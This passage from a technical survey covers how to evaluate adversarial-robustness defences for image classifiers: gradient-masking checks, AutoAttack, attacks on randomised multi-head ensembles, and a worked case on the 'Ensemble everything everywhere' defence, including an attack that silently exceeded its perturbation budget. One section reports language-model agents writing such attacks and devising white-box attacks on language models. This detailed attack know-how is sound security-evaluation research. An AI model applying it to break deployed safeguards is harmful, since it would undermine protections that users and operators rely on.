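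If the surface is rough with the draw active but smooth in the other two plots, the draw causes the noise and the averaged loss gives usable gradients. If the fixed heads slope in different directions and their average is nearly flat, their gradients cancel, so the attack should target smaller groups of heads, as LCA does. If the surface is rough with a single head fixed, this suggests masking inside that head. If the surface is smooth but flat in every plot, the cross-entropy loss may be saturated, and plotting the margin instead would show any slope the saturation hides.

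Each plot covers only two directions in the 3,072-dimensional input space of a CIFAR-10 image. Even if the slope in that slice is clean, a much closer adversarial example could exist outside it.

### Steps, restarts and record-keeping

Before adding steps to the attack, the evaluator should check which image it returns. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in four widely used libraries returned the image from the last step, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier. If the defence selects heads at random, the attack should keep the image with the lowest expected accuracy over all heads, because an image that fooled the head drawn at one step may not fool any other.

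The convergence test tracks the lowest value so far of the loss that the attack minimises, and flags a run if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement. It flagged ADP's original ten-step attack on every image, which was inevitable because the last ten steps were the whole run. The flag is still reasonable, since so short a run gives no evidence of convergence.

The evaluator doubles the number of steps until accuracy stops falling, then adds restarts until they no longer lower it. Passing this check shows that the attack has finished optimising its objective, but the objective may still be the wrong one, as the averaged loss was for BAT.

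### Weaker attacks should not win

An attacker who can take 100 gradient steps could also take only one, and an attacker with the weights could ignore them and use only queries. So if a restricted attack does more damage than an unrestricted one, the unrestricted attack is using its extra steps or access poorly.

The comparison that needs the least compute is between PGD and a single gradient step of length epsilon. If the single step succeeds more often, PGD's later gradients are pointing it in the wrong direction or its step size is badly chosen. If PGD succeeds more often, that is little evidence that the attack was run well, because even a run that stops far too early usually beats one step.

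Accuracy under a suite such as AutoAttack cannot be higher than under its strongest attack, so a higher figure means there is a bug. The differences between the component attacks are more informative. The table shows three CIFAR-10 networks from Croce and Hein's evaluation, at epsilon 8/255 or 0.031.

| Accuracy under | Adversarial training | Adversarial interpolation | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
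| No attack | 87.14% | 90.25% | 79.28% |
| PGD variant, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 71.40% | 39.99% |
| PGD variant, score-gap loss | 44.28% | 37.54% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 44.75% | 38.99% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack (queries only) | 53.10% | 66.88% | 20.44% |
| All four together | 44.04% | 36.45% | 18.50% |

On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient attacks give accuracies within half a point of each other, and Square Attack is weaker, as expected. On the second network, changing the loss lowers accuracy by 34 points, so the cross-entropy gradient is unreliable for attacking it. On the third network, which has discontinuous activations, FAB achieves nothing, while Square Attack beats every gradient attack by more than 11 points, a strong sign of gradient masking. *RobustBench* now automatically flags an evaluation if Square Attack beats the gradient attacks.

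Neither loss is always better. Pintor and colleagues attacked a defence that rejects suspicious images and measured 2% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 20% with the score-gap loss, which fails when all the scores are nearly equal.

A narrow win for Square Attack is less worrying. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it beat the gradient attacks on eight of nine networks by between 0.6 and 5.6 points. One of the eight is mathematically proven to have at least 93.32% robust accuracy. The best gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 94.88% and Square Attack reduced it to 93.97%, so the gradient attack was slightly weak, but the proof shows that the network was robust.

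Transfer attacks should also be compared with the direct white-box attack. Good sources are a single-head network with the same architecture and an adversarially trained network. If images computed on either one fool the defence more often than the direct attack does, the direct attack needs fixing. If they don't, the source network may have been a poor match for the defence.

### Why randomness can defeat query-only attacks

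Square Attack proposes a random change to the image and keeps it if the loss improves. If the defence draws a new head for every query, the loss also changes with the draw. The attack can then reject a useful change or accept a useless one because of which head was drawn. If it stores the best loss it has seen, a single lucky draw can make it reject real improvements for the rest of the run.

Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 between draws, and a proposed change would raise the average loss by 0.01. If the noise is normally distributed, comparing one query before the change with one after it gives the right decision 50.6% of the time. Averaging 20 queries on each side raises that to 52.5%. Judging a single proposal correctly 95% of the time would take about 13,500 queries on each side. A gradient attack is less affected by this noise because each backward pass gives 3,072 derivatives,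 and some of the noise averages out over many steps.

Results on randomised defences fit this explanation. Square Attack reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained network in the table 80% as much as cross-entropy PGD did. On one randomised CIFAR-10 defence in Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack lowered accuracy from 82.39% to 78.61%, while PGD lowered it to 48.81%, so Square Attack's reduction was only 11% as large. Square Attack averaged 20 passes for each decision but ran for only 1,000 iterations instead of the usual 5,000, so noise may not account for the whole difference.

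A randomised defence that survives query-only attacks may still be masking its gradients, because the noise can hide adversarial examples from those attacks while the masking hides them from gradient-based ones. An evaluator who has the weights can remove the noise by running Square Attack on the exact average loss over all heads. If Square Attack then succeeds more often than PGD on the same loss, the defence is probably masking its gradients.

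### Larger epsilon

Accuracy should fall to zero as epsilon grows. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an epsilon of 0.5 in the maximum norm, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The defence then responds to every image the same way, so it gets only 10% right on a test set with ten equally common classes. If PGD leaves 30% accuracy at that epsilon, it has failed to find adversarial examples that need no optimisation. At an epsilon of 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other.

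Pintor and colleagues run an attack with no limit on perturbation size on ten images and raise a flag if it fails on any of them. Using AutoAttack's two PGD variants, they tried this test on six published robust models. It flagged all six, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. The flag doesn't show how far off an evaluation is. For one model, the unlimited attack failed on three or four of the ten images, but AutoAttack lowered the model's reported accuracy at 8/255 only from 62.5% to 59.53%. The flag is more convincing for another model, where the attacks failed on all ten images and accuracy within epsilon appeared to be 90%, well above the leaderboard's top accuracy of 75.28%.

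A pass is also limited evidence, because large perturbations can succeed by destroying the picture even if the gradients are useless for finding small ones. It helps to plot accuracy at several values of epsilon between zero and 0.5. A curve that stays flat and then drops suddenly suggests that the attack works only when it can make crude changes.

### Checks that need several heads

The evaluator can attack each head alone and test the resulting images on every head. For three heads, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

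| Attack computed on | Accuracy of head 1 | Accuracy of head 2 | Accuracy of head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 5% | 10% | 8% |
| Head 2 | 12% | 6% | 9% |
| Head 3 | 70% | 72% | 60% |

Head 3 appears to keep 60% accuracy when attacked with its own gradients, but attacks on the other heads reduce its accuracy to 8% or 9%. Its gradients are therefore masked, and any joint attack should rely on the gradients of the other two heads. The joint attack must do at least as well on each image as the best single-head attack. If it doesn't, there is a problem with its objective or its optimisation.

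AutoAttack can spoil this test. As Pintor and colleagues point out, it returns the unaltered image whenever it fails on the network it is attacking. If an attack on head 1 fails, heads 2 and 3 are therefore tested on the unaltered image, even if the attack passed through points that would have fooled them. A PGD attack avoids this problem if it returns the point with the highest loss, whether or not that point fools head 1.

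Transfer rates also help interpret the cosines between input gradients. High cosines and high transfer mean the heads behave almost alike. When both are low, the heads differ near the image, and only a joint attack can show whether one perturbation fools them all. High cosines with low transfer often mean that the attack barely crosses the boundary of the head it targets, so the attack should continue until it reaches a larger margin.

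If the cosines between the heads' gradients are low but attacks transfer well between heads, the gradients are probably noisy. Suppose each head's gradient is the sum of the same unit vector and independent noise of length 3. The cosine between two heads' gradients would then be about 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, although the useful part of the gradients is identical. Averaging each gradient over 100 slightly shifted copies of the image would shrink the noise to 0.3 and raise the cosine to about 0.92, if the noise is independent between copies. If a defence's cosines rise sharply under this averaging, its gradients are noisy and its heads may be much less diverse than they seem.

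The evaluator can measure how much the defence depends on choosing a head at random by using one fixed head for both the attack and the test, then repeating this for every head. If each fixed head keeps about 5% accuracy while the complete defence seems to keep 50%, almost all the apparent robustness comes from the random choice. That robustness could be real if no perturbation fools many heads at once, so the evaluator next tries a stronger joint attack, such as ARC or LCA. If the fixed heads do about as well as the complete defence, the random choice adds little, and the evaluator can concentrate on testing each head as an ordinary classifier.

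For a defence with an aggregation rule, the corresponding test replaces the rule with the mean of the members' logits. The evaluator attacks this version, then tries the resulting images on the real defence. If the images fool both, the original rule was mainly interfering with the gradients. If they fool only the version using the mean, the rule may add some protection, or the mean may be a poor substitute for it. Pintor and colleagues treat this second result as a warning that the attack is not properly adaptive. Trying a closer substitute, such as softened votes, can help show which explanation is right.

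### Imbalanced gradients

An attack can also fail when gradients are smooth and non-zero, because the gradients of two parts of its loss point in different directions. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies the margin loss $z_r - z_y$, where $z_y$ is the score of the true class and $z_r$ is the highest score of any other class. The attack can succeed by raising $z_r$ or by lowering $z_y$. If one term has a much steeper gradient than the other, it determines the attack's direction, even if following the other term would lead to an adversarial example.

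Their illustration has a single input value, which starts at 0 and can move anywhere between −2 and +2. Moving right lowers the true class's score quickly but also lowers the rival's, and the classifier is still correct at +2. Moving left raises the rival's score, slowly at first, and the classifier is wrong at −2. The combined gradient points right, so PGD ends at +2 and misses the adversarial example at −2.

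To measure the imbalance, Ma and colleagues take the pixel values that the two terms push in opposite directions. They add up the absolute margin gradients where the $z_r$ term is stronger, do the same where the $-z_y$ term is stronger, and divide the larger sum by the smaller. A high ratio shows that one term dominates, but it doesn't predict how far robustness has been overestimated.

The more direct check is to attack each term alone. On four defences with high ratios, including adversarial interpolation, raising $z_r$ alone fooled more images than attacking the full margin, but on a network with standard adversarial training it fooled fewer. The cross-entropy attack performed about as well as lowering $z_y$ alone on the imbalanced networks, which helps explain why it left adversarial interpolation at 71.40% in the earlier table.

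Ma and colleagues' margin decomposition attack turns this check into a full attack. The first stage follows only one term, alternating between $z_r$ and $-z_y$ across restarts. The second stage continues from there with the full margin. For six of 17 adversarially trained defences, this lowered accuracy by over two points more than the best single attack did. They name label smoothing, which trains a network towards less extreme probabilities, as a major cause of the imbalance.

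Ensemble members can be imbalanced in the same way. When their probabilities are averaged, the least confident member dominates the gradient. An attacker can address this by first finding images that fool each member separately, then starting the joint attack from those images. Margin decomposition likewise attacks the two scores separately before attacking them jointly.

### Planting adversarial examples

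All the checks so far look for symptoms. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead build a version of the defence that certainly has an adversarial example for each image, and see whether the attack can find it. Their binarisation test works as follows for an image $x$:

1. Sample 999 points inside the permitted region around $x$, and one point at a corner of the region, where every pixel value has changed by the full epsilon.
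2. Pass all of them, and $x$ itself, through the defence's unchanged backbone to get their features.
3. Train a new linear head with two classes, one for $x$ and the inner points and one for the corner point. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Rescale the head's weights so that its scores cover the same range as the original ones, since very large or small scores can themselves make an attack fail.
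5. Run the original attack on the new classifier. The corner point is a valid adversarial example, so the attack should succeed.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of images. A random search with a few hundred points provides a baseline, because a test that random search can pass is too easy. Moving the decision boundary closer to the planted point makes the test harder. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and relaxing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, then checking that random search still does much worse.

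Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 defences whose original evaluations were all flawed, and it detected the flaws in 11. One attack found the planted example on only 4% of images. The evaluation code let the statistics in the network's normalisation layers change during the attack. After they froze those statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example, and the real defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

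One of the two misses was EMPIR, an ensemble whose members store numbers at different precisions. Its original attack pushed each image away from the defence's predicted class, not the true class. If the defence had already misclassified an image, the attack could therefore correct the mistake. The test cannot detect this bug because the binary classifier is always right at the start. In the other miss, the test was too easy, as random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

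An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four improved attacks broke their defences but still scored below 95%, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist. The main drawback is the compute required. The whole study took about 2,500 GPU hours, or roughly 190 for each defence, using 512 test images.

For a defence with several heads, the test needs one new binary head for each original head and the same inference rule. Zimmermann and colleagues trained such a set of heads for the ensemble based on error-correcting codes, and the test showed that its evaluation was weak. If the defence selects heads at random, the planted point should fool every new head, so a good attack should bring expected accuracy to zero. The new heads could easily become almost identical because they train on the same points. Training them with the defence's orthogonality penalty would keep the test closer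 to the original defence.

Even then, the test replaces DIO's heads, which are where its designers put the diversity. A pass shows that the attack can get through the backbone and handle the random draw of a head, but the original heads could still hinder the attack in ways the new ones do not. A variant of the test could plant a different point for each head. At least one head can then always be fooled, so an attack that leaves expected accuracy at 100% has failed in the same way as PGD on the averaged loss did in the two-head example.

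### What standard tools catch and miss

AutoAttack's version for randomised models averages 20 gradients before each PGD step, and its Square Attack accepts a change only if the average loss over 20 passes improves. It drops FAB because that attack returns points very close to the decision boundary, where a small random variation can undo the misclassification. Croce and Hein repeated each measurement five times and, for each image, counted the attack that did best on average.

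In nine tests of randomised defences, this version always found lower accuracy than the original papers reported, by more than ten points in seven cases. It works against defences that add moderate noise to a smooth network. Random head selection is harder for it because it still optimises an averaged loss, and more draws only make the estimate of that average more precise. AutoAttack now prints warnings when it detects randomness or zero gradients, and an evaluator who sees one should design a different attack.

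Newer suites mainly improve the search on deterministic networks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combine minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. Recording that size for every test image gives accuracy at all values of epsilon in a single run, so checking larger epsilon takes almost no extra computation. The same results show whether the ranking of two defences depends on the chosen epsilon. On CIFAR-10, changing epsilon in the Euclidean norm moved 17 of the 20 defences by at least five places in the ranking.

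Scionis and colleagues chose the attacks and their query budgets on 17 models, then tested the resulting suite on 13 others. With 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, the suite matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models in the maximum norm and 12 of the 13 in the Euclidean norm. The improvement in the maximum norm is small. On a scale where 100% is the best result from their whole pool of attacks, AutoAttack scored at least 98.2% on every held-out model, and the new suite scored at least 99.1%.

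Those models were all adversarially trained, and none had random heads. Like FAB, a minimum-norm attack is also a poor fit for random head selection, because its final point lies on a boundary and each head has a different boundary. The attack would have to search for the smallest perturbation that lowers expected accuracy to a stated level, such as 50%.

Other tools check for gradient masking before the compute-intensive attacks start. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that 92% of the configurations his toolkit flagged did have masked gradients, but this figure doesn't measure how many masked models the toolkit missed.

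### AI agents as attackers

Agents built on language models can now write some of these attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* gives an agent a defence's code, a working function that returns its predictions, an epsilon and 1,000 images. The benchmark contains 51 real, runnable implementations, filtered from an initial pool of 612,495 papers, plus 24 simplified exercises. An agent breaks a defence if it lowers the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

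In the first version of the benchmark, from March 2025, the agent worked in four stages. Using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it produced a working prediction function for 31 of the 51 real defences, usable gradients for 22, a successful single-step attack for 13 and a successful iterative attack for 11. Most of the failures came before any optimisation began. On some randomised defences, the agent failed at the first stage because the outputs changed between runs and it didn't identify its correct function as correct. When masked gradients caused an iterative attack to fail, the agent never found the cause. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow.

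By July 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* reported that Claude Opus 4 could break 30% of the real defences by itself, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much stronger models have followed, so these figures are best read as a minimum for what agents can do. In a related field, *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

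Even AutoAttack would not meet the benchmark's threshold for breaking the adversarially trained network in the earlier table, because the network's accuracy under that attack is 44.04%, just over half of its 87.14% on unaltered images. Some of the unbroken defences may therefore be robust, and others may only have code that is hard to run.

Attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the first version, so using an agent adds little to the cost of a human evaluation. For a multi-head defence, the evaluator can give the agent separate, differentiable access to every head and a function that computes expected accuracy exactly, so that it can skip the stages where earlier agents got stuck. The evaluator can easily verify a successful attack by running the images through the defence. A failed attack by the agent should count as no stronger evidence of robustness than any other failed attack,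 and the agent's code should go through the same checks.

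## A worked evaluation: the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence

Between August 2024 and February 2025, the robust accuracy reported for this defence fell from near the top of the public leaderboard to about 11%, and its attackers made a serious mistake during that period. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, without adversarial training. These would have ranked third and first, respectively, on *RobustBench* at the time. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) then presented an adaptive attack on the defence.

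### How the defence works

The defence first makes four copies of each image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels, and slightly alters its contrast and colour. It then scales the copies to the same size and stacks them into one input with 12 colour channels instead of three. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the small, constant movements of the human eye.

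The backbone is a ResNet152, a standard image classifier with 152 layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took a copy pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They then froze the backbone and trained linear heads on its intermediate and last layers. Each head, together with the layers below it, is one member of what they call a self-ensemble. Their most robust model combines three self-ensembles from separate training runs.

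"Ensemble everything everywhere" motivates this design with an experiment on how attacks transfer between layers. Attacks on the final classifier of an ordinary ResNet152 left the heads on all but the last few layers with most of their accuracy. Attacks on an early layer mainly fooled early layers, and the same held for middle and late layers. But each attack targeted only one layer. The DVERGE results showed that images that fool every member of an ensemble can be common even when attacks on a single member rarely transfer.

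The heads differ because they read different layers, and no orthogonality penalty pushes them apart. The case therefore can't show whether such a penalty works, but it does show how an aggregation rule and random noise can affect the evaluation of a multi-head network.

### CrossMax on five heads

The members' scores pass through an aggregation rule called CrossMax. If $z^m_c$ is the score of head $m$ for class $c$, the rule computes

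$$a^m_c = z^m_c - \max_j z^m_j, \qquad b^m_c = a^m_c - \max_n a^n_c, \qquad Y_c = \text{the } k\text{th highest of } b^1_c, b^2_c, \ldots$$

and chooses the class with the highest $Y_c$. The first subtraction sets every head's top class to zero, so that no head gains influence from large scores. The second sets the best score in each class to zero. For self-ensembles $k$ is usually 3, while for several equally good networks Fort and Lakshminarayanan take the median. They compare the rule to a Vickrey auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so that one extravagant bid does not set the price.

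Suppose five heads look at a picture of a dog, and an attacker has badly fooled head 5:

| | Raw scores (dog, cat, ship) | After the first subtraction | After the second subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 5, 3, −1 | 0, −2, −6 | 0, −2, −3 |
| Head 2 | 4, 3, 1 | 0, −1, −3 | 0, −1, 0 |
| Head 3 | 6, 2, −1 | 0, −4, −7 | 0, −4, −4 |
| Head 4 | 3, 0, −1 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −3, −1 |
| Head 5 | 0, 20, 1 | −20, 0, −19 | −20, 0, −16 |

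The raw scores average 3.6 for dog, 5.6 for cat and −0.2 for ship, so averaging the logits wrongly predicts cat. CrossMax correctly predicts dog because the third-highest values in the last column are 0 for dog, −2 for cat and −3 for ship. Cat cannot beat dog while at least three heads rank dog first, so the attacker has to fool at least two more heads.

A class's score under this rule depends more on how consistently the heads score it than on how highly they score it. If every head scored ship exactly 4 below that head's top class, the second subtraction would turn all five ship scores into zeros. Ship would then tie with dog, although no head ranks ship first.

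CrossMax also gives an attacker very little gradient. Dog's final score stays at exactly zero as long as at least three heads rank dog first, so its gradient is zero. Cat's final score of −2 is head 1's cat score minus head 1's dog score, so heads 2, 3 and 4 contribute nothing to it. If PGD raises head 1's value for cat above −1, head 2's value becomes the third highest and the gradient switches to head 2. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this switching. It makes the attack harder to optimise, but a perturbation that fools three heads together could still exist.

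### The designers' evidence

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. For each model, they report a headline accuracy under attack and the accuracy under each of the suite's two PGD variants.

| Model, without adversarial training | Unaltered images | Headline robust accuracy | Cross-entropy attack | Score-gap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, several resolutions but one head | 89.17% | 41.44% | 32.81% | 21.88% |
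| CIFAR-10, one self-ensemble | 87.14% | 53.12% | 50.00% | 43.75% |
| CIFAR-10, three self-ensembles | 90.20% | 71.88% | 68.75% | 68.75% |
| CIFAR-100, one self-ensemble | 65.71% | 46.29% | 34.77% | 30.08% |
| CIFAR-100, three self-ensembles | 67.71% | 48.16% | 40.63% | 37.32% |

In every row, the headline accuracy is higher than the accuracy under either attack, probably because Fort and Lakshminarayanan fed the attacked images back through the defence, which drew new noise and classified some of them correctly. Testing with new noise fairly measures a single attempt, but the gap means that many of AutoAttack's successes depended on a favourable draw of the noise, so the attack had not found perturbations that work under most draws. On CIFAR-100, the claim to first place also depends on which figure one uses, since the leaderboard's best model had 42.67%.

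The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 test images, so sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about four points at 72%.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested for gradient masking on a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble with light adversarial training. They replaced the last step of CrossMax, which took the second-highest value in this model, with a plain mean, and robust accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%. They expected masking to cause a much larger fall, so they concluded that the second-highest rule was probably not hiding gradients by accident. However, they attacked each version through its own gradients, and both versions kept the random noise and the two subtractions. A more direct test would compute adversarial images on a version that averages the heads and then try them on the real defence.

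Their most striking evidence was that attacks on this defence drew features of the target class, whereas attacks on ordinary networks produce patterns that look like noise. One attack added an edge that split a pear into two apples, and another turned a cloud into the snow on a mountain. Starting from a plain grey image, gradient descent produced recognisable pictures of many classes. An ordinary ResNet152 and an adversarially trained network also classified one of these pictures, an apple, correctly, while images computed on either of those two networks were classified as the target class only by the network they came from. Fort and Lakshminarayanan take this as support for their Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, that a model whose adversarial attacks typically make sense to people will also be robust.

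The pictures are evidence that the gradients carry information about the classes, but they don't settle whether the defence is robust at 8/255. The pear and the cloud come from attacks with a budget of up to 128/255, which is enough to repaint most of an image. The pictures also show only the perturbations that gradient descent finds. If the gradients are masked, gradient descent can miss smaller, less meaningful perturbations.

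Another experiment in the same paper weakens the link further. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers together, writing the perturbation as a sum of patterns at many resolutions and adding noise and random shifts during the attack. The perturbations were again recognisable pictures, although these classifiers had no special defence. Recognisable perturbations can therefore come from the resolutions, noise and shifts used in the attack. The defence applies all three to its input, so every gradient passes through them.

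### The warning signs and the attack

Zhang and colleagues attacked a version of the defence that was based on the designers' public demonstration notebook and is weaker than the model behind the 72% claim. Before building their attack, they found two signs of masking. The loss around test images was spiky, which can be caused by random noise or by an aggregation rule that keeps switching between heads. The standard attack also found the planted adversarial example on only 60% of images in the binarisation test, far below the 95% pass mark.

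They then changed the attack in stages. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 from the revised version of their paper, which corrects an error described below.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | |
| PGD with many more steps | 54.0% | −7.8 |
| Transfer from a copy that averages the heads | 32.6% | −21.4 |
| Averaging over the random choices | 27.5% | −5.1 |
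| Further tuning | 11.3% | −16.2 |
| Best of two attacks on each image | 10.9% | −0.4 |

Plain PGD did more damage than AutoAttack just by running for longer. AutoAttack's own PGD variants are normally stronger than plain PGD, so this alone suggests that AutoAttack's result was far from the worst case.

The largest drop came from replacing CrossMax with the mean over the heads. The attackers computed adversarial images on this modified copy and tested them on the original defence. This did much more damage than attacking through CrossMax, even though it used less information about the defence. At least 21 points of the apparent robustness therefore came from CrossMax obstructing the gradient. The mean works better as a target because every head contributes to its gradient at every step.

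The substitute can be fooled before the real defence is. In the five-head example, the mean chose cat when only one head was wrong, while CrossMax still chose dog. The attack therefore has to continue until the real defence gives the wrong answer, and to check this over several random draws.

Averaging over the random choices lowered robust accuracy by another five points, so the noise also hindered the attack. The drop might look larger if averaging were applied first, since a long PGD run already averages out some of the noise from step to step.

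Tuning the attack then removed more than half of the remaining robustness. This drop is hard to attribute to one part of the defence, because the attack already dealt with both the rule and the noise. It does show that handling the known causes of masking is not enough if the evaluator keeps the first settings that seem to work. Choosing the better of two attacks for each image, one of them based on AutoAttack's version of PGD, changed almost nothing. This is mild evidence that the search had converged, although the two attacks are similar and could miss the same adversarial examples.

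On CIFAR-100, the full attack reduced robust accuracy from 48% to 14%.

Zhang and colleagues used 100 test images and averaged the results over ten runs. The spread between runs reflects the randomness of the defence and the attack, but a different set of 100 images would also change the figures. The standard deviation from the choice of images is about five points at 62% and three points at 11%. That is much too small to make the original claim plausible, but large enough that the final 0.4 points are not meaningful.

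The remaining 10.9% accuracy does not measure what the heads contribute, because the same attack would also have to be run on a network with the four resolutions and a single head. AutoAttack already reduced such a network to 41.44% in the designers' own tests. For comparison, the adversarially trained network of 2017 keeps 44.04% under AutoAttack.

### The attackers' mistake

The first version of the attack, from November 2024, appeared to reduce the defence's accuracy almost to zero. Fort (2025) found that the attack had exceeded its own limit on perturbation size, as he describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. He had tried to reproduce the result with code that tracked the size of every perturbation, failed, and then read the attackers' code.

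The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Each round after the first started from the output of the previous one, and the code kept the perturbation within 8/255 of that starting image instead of the original. The permitted changes therefore added up. Fort measured total perturbations of about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. Twenty rounds allowed up to 160/255, and one of the attack's images differed from its original by 83/255, which is plainly visible.

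A budget of 160/255 is enough to turn every image into the same grey, so the near-zero accuracy was no evidence about robustness at 8/255.

Fort reported the problem in December 2024. Jie Zhang, the first author, agreed by email on 10 December, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, publicly acknowledged "an unfortunate mistake" two days later. The paper was revised in February 2025 with corrected results and a new title, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*.

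Most checks on an evaluation are designed to detect attacks that are too weak, and this evaluation would probably have passed them all. The attack converged, beat every weaker attack, and reduced accuracy to almost zero. Zhang and colleagues now save their adversarial examples to disk and check them with a separate script. Such a script can load each original image from the dataset, find the largest difference between it and the saved image, and run the defence again on the saved image. The script shares no variables with the attack, so it doesn't matter which image the attack code treated as the original. It takes a few lines of code and almost no computation, and it lets the defence's designers verify a result without running the attack themselves.

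### What remains in dispute

Fort maintains that the defence keeps "non-trivial" robustness. His own attack, limited to 8/255, left more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a self-ensemble with heads on all 54 layers the design uses. That model is much stronger than the demonstration version. The two results are compatible because they come from different models and attacks, and Fort calls his figure preliminary. If "more than 20%" means only slightly more, his attack also removed over half of the 46% accuracy that the published self-ensemble kept under AutoAttack.

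In his master's thesis, *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, Jabary (2025) reproduced the defence and tested it on CIFAR-10 with a single gradient step, PGD and coloured geometric masks. He found the architecture promising, but concluded that it cannot provide "zero-cost robustness" without adversarial training. The best of the training methods he compared combined the noise, a random reordering of the resolutions and a small amount of adversarial training. Reordering the resolutions alone reduced robustness. This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, though Jabary did not use their adapted attack.

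Fort also objects that some successful attacks change what the picture shows, so the defence should not lose credit for them. In a lecture in November 2024, he showed two images that his attack had altered by at most 8/255. The defence classified a house as a road and the sea as a mountain, and most of the audience chose the same wrong answers from a short list of classes.

This can happen with images of 32 by 32 pixels, some of which are hard to recognise even before an attack. But two chosen examples and a short list of answers don't show how often it happens. A fair test would show people a random sample of successful attacks and the unaltered originals, and let them choose from every class. It would also have to include attacks on an adversarially trained network, because discounting ambiguous images would raise that network's robust accuracy too.

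## Re-reading the published results of two orthogonality defences

DIO and BORT both train their members with an orthogonality penalty and draw one member at random for each prediction. Nobody outside the two design teams appears to have published an attack on either, so the evidence is the teams' own results. Those results suggest that DIO gains little robustness against gradient attacks, and that nearly all of BORT's reported gain comes from choosing a member at random, which attackers can work around.

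Fang and colleagues published DIO in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in May 2024. BORT does not appear to have a journal version. Neither defence qualifies for *RobustBench*, which excludes randomised classifiers.

### DIO's two adaptive attacks

Fang and colleagues wanted to know whether the random draw was only hiding the gradients, and whether each head was robust by itself. They used two adaptive attacks, neither of which involves a random draw. The first runs PGD on the average loss of all the heads and tests the resulting images on every head. The second runs PGD on one head at a time and tests each head on the images made against it.

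Fang and colleagues ran both attacks, with 20 and 100 steps, on two versions of WideResNet-34-10, a large network. One had ten heads and standard adversarial training, and the other had 40 heads and used GAIRAT, a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to images close to the decision boundary. In both networks, every head scored higher than a single-head network with the same training. They concluded that their attacks had "completely eliminated" the influence of gradient masking.

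An earlier version of their paper gives the average accuracy of the 40 GAIRAT heads:

| Network and attack | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DIO with GAIRAT, PGD on the averaged loss | 67.58% | 67.40% |
| DIO with GAIRAT, PGD on each head | 67.06% | 66.86% |
| Single head with GAIRAT, ordinary PGD | 59.13% | 59.12% |

AutoAttack reduced the same DIO network to 50.36% accuracy. The adaptive attacks therefore missed adversarial examples on at least 16% of the test images, although they used full knowledge of the design and AutoAttack used none. The single-head GAIRAT network shows a similar gap, with 59.12% accuracy under PGD and 38.04% under AutoAttack, so the cause is probably GAIRAT and not the extra heads. Both adaptive attacks use the cross-entropy loss, which evidently works badly on networks trained this way, even when the random draw is removed.

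The averaged loss can also mislead an attack when heads have different weaknesses, as it did with boosted adversarial training, but this is unlikely to matter much here. For any one perturbation, the defence's expected accuracy is the average accuracy of its heads, which cannot be lower than their average when each head faces its own worst perturbation. If PGD finds that worst perturbation for each head, the best joint attack would leave between 67.06% and 67.58% accuracy after 20 steps, so the attacker would lose at most 0.52 points by having to fool all 40 heads with the same image.

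So the heads seem to share nearly all the weaknesses that cross-entropy PGD can find. Orthogonal weights have not made them fail on different perturbations. Any real gain must come from the backbone, as Fang and colleagues expected. They present the second adaptive attack as evidence for this because it tests each head on its own.

The second attack may add less evidence than it seems to. Its averages, 67.06% and 66.86%, match the ordinary PGD results in the paper's main table to the hundredth of a point, so both sets of figures probably come from the same measurement.

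### Small gains under PGD, large ones under Square

The next table compares the ten-head WideResNet with its single-head counterpart on CIFAR-10, both with standard adversarial training. It uses the checkpoint (a copy saved during training) that Fang and colleagues label as best for each network. The DIO figures are averages over the heads, so they measure expected accuracy.

| | No attack | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | Square |
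|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 86.48% | 52.10% | 51.81% | 49.96% | 73.88% |
| DIO, ten heads | 86.20% | 53.80% | 53.33% | 52.05% | 83.00% |
| Difference in points | −0.28 | +1.70 | +1.52 | +2.09 | +9.12 |

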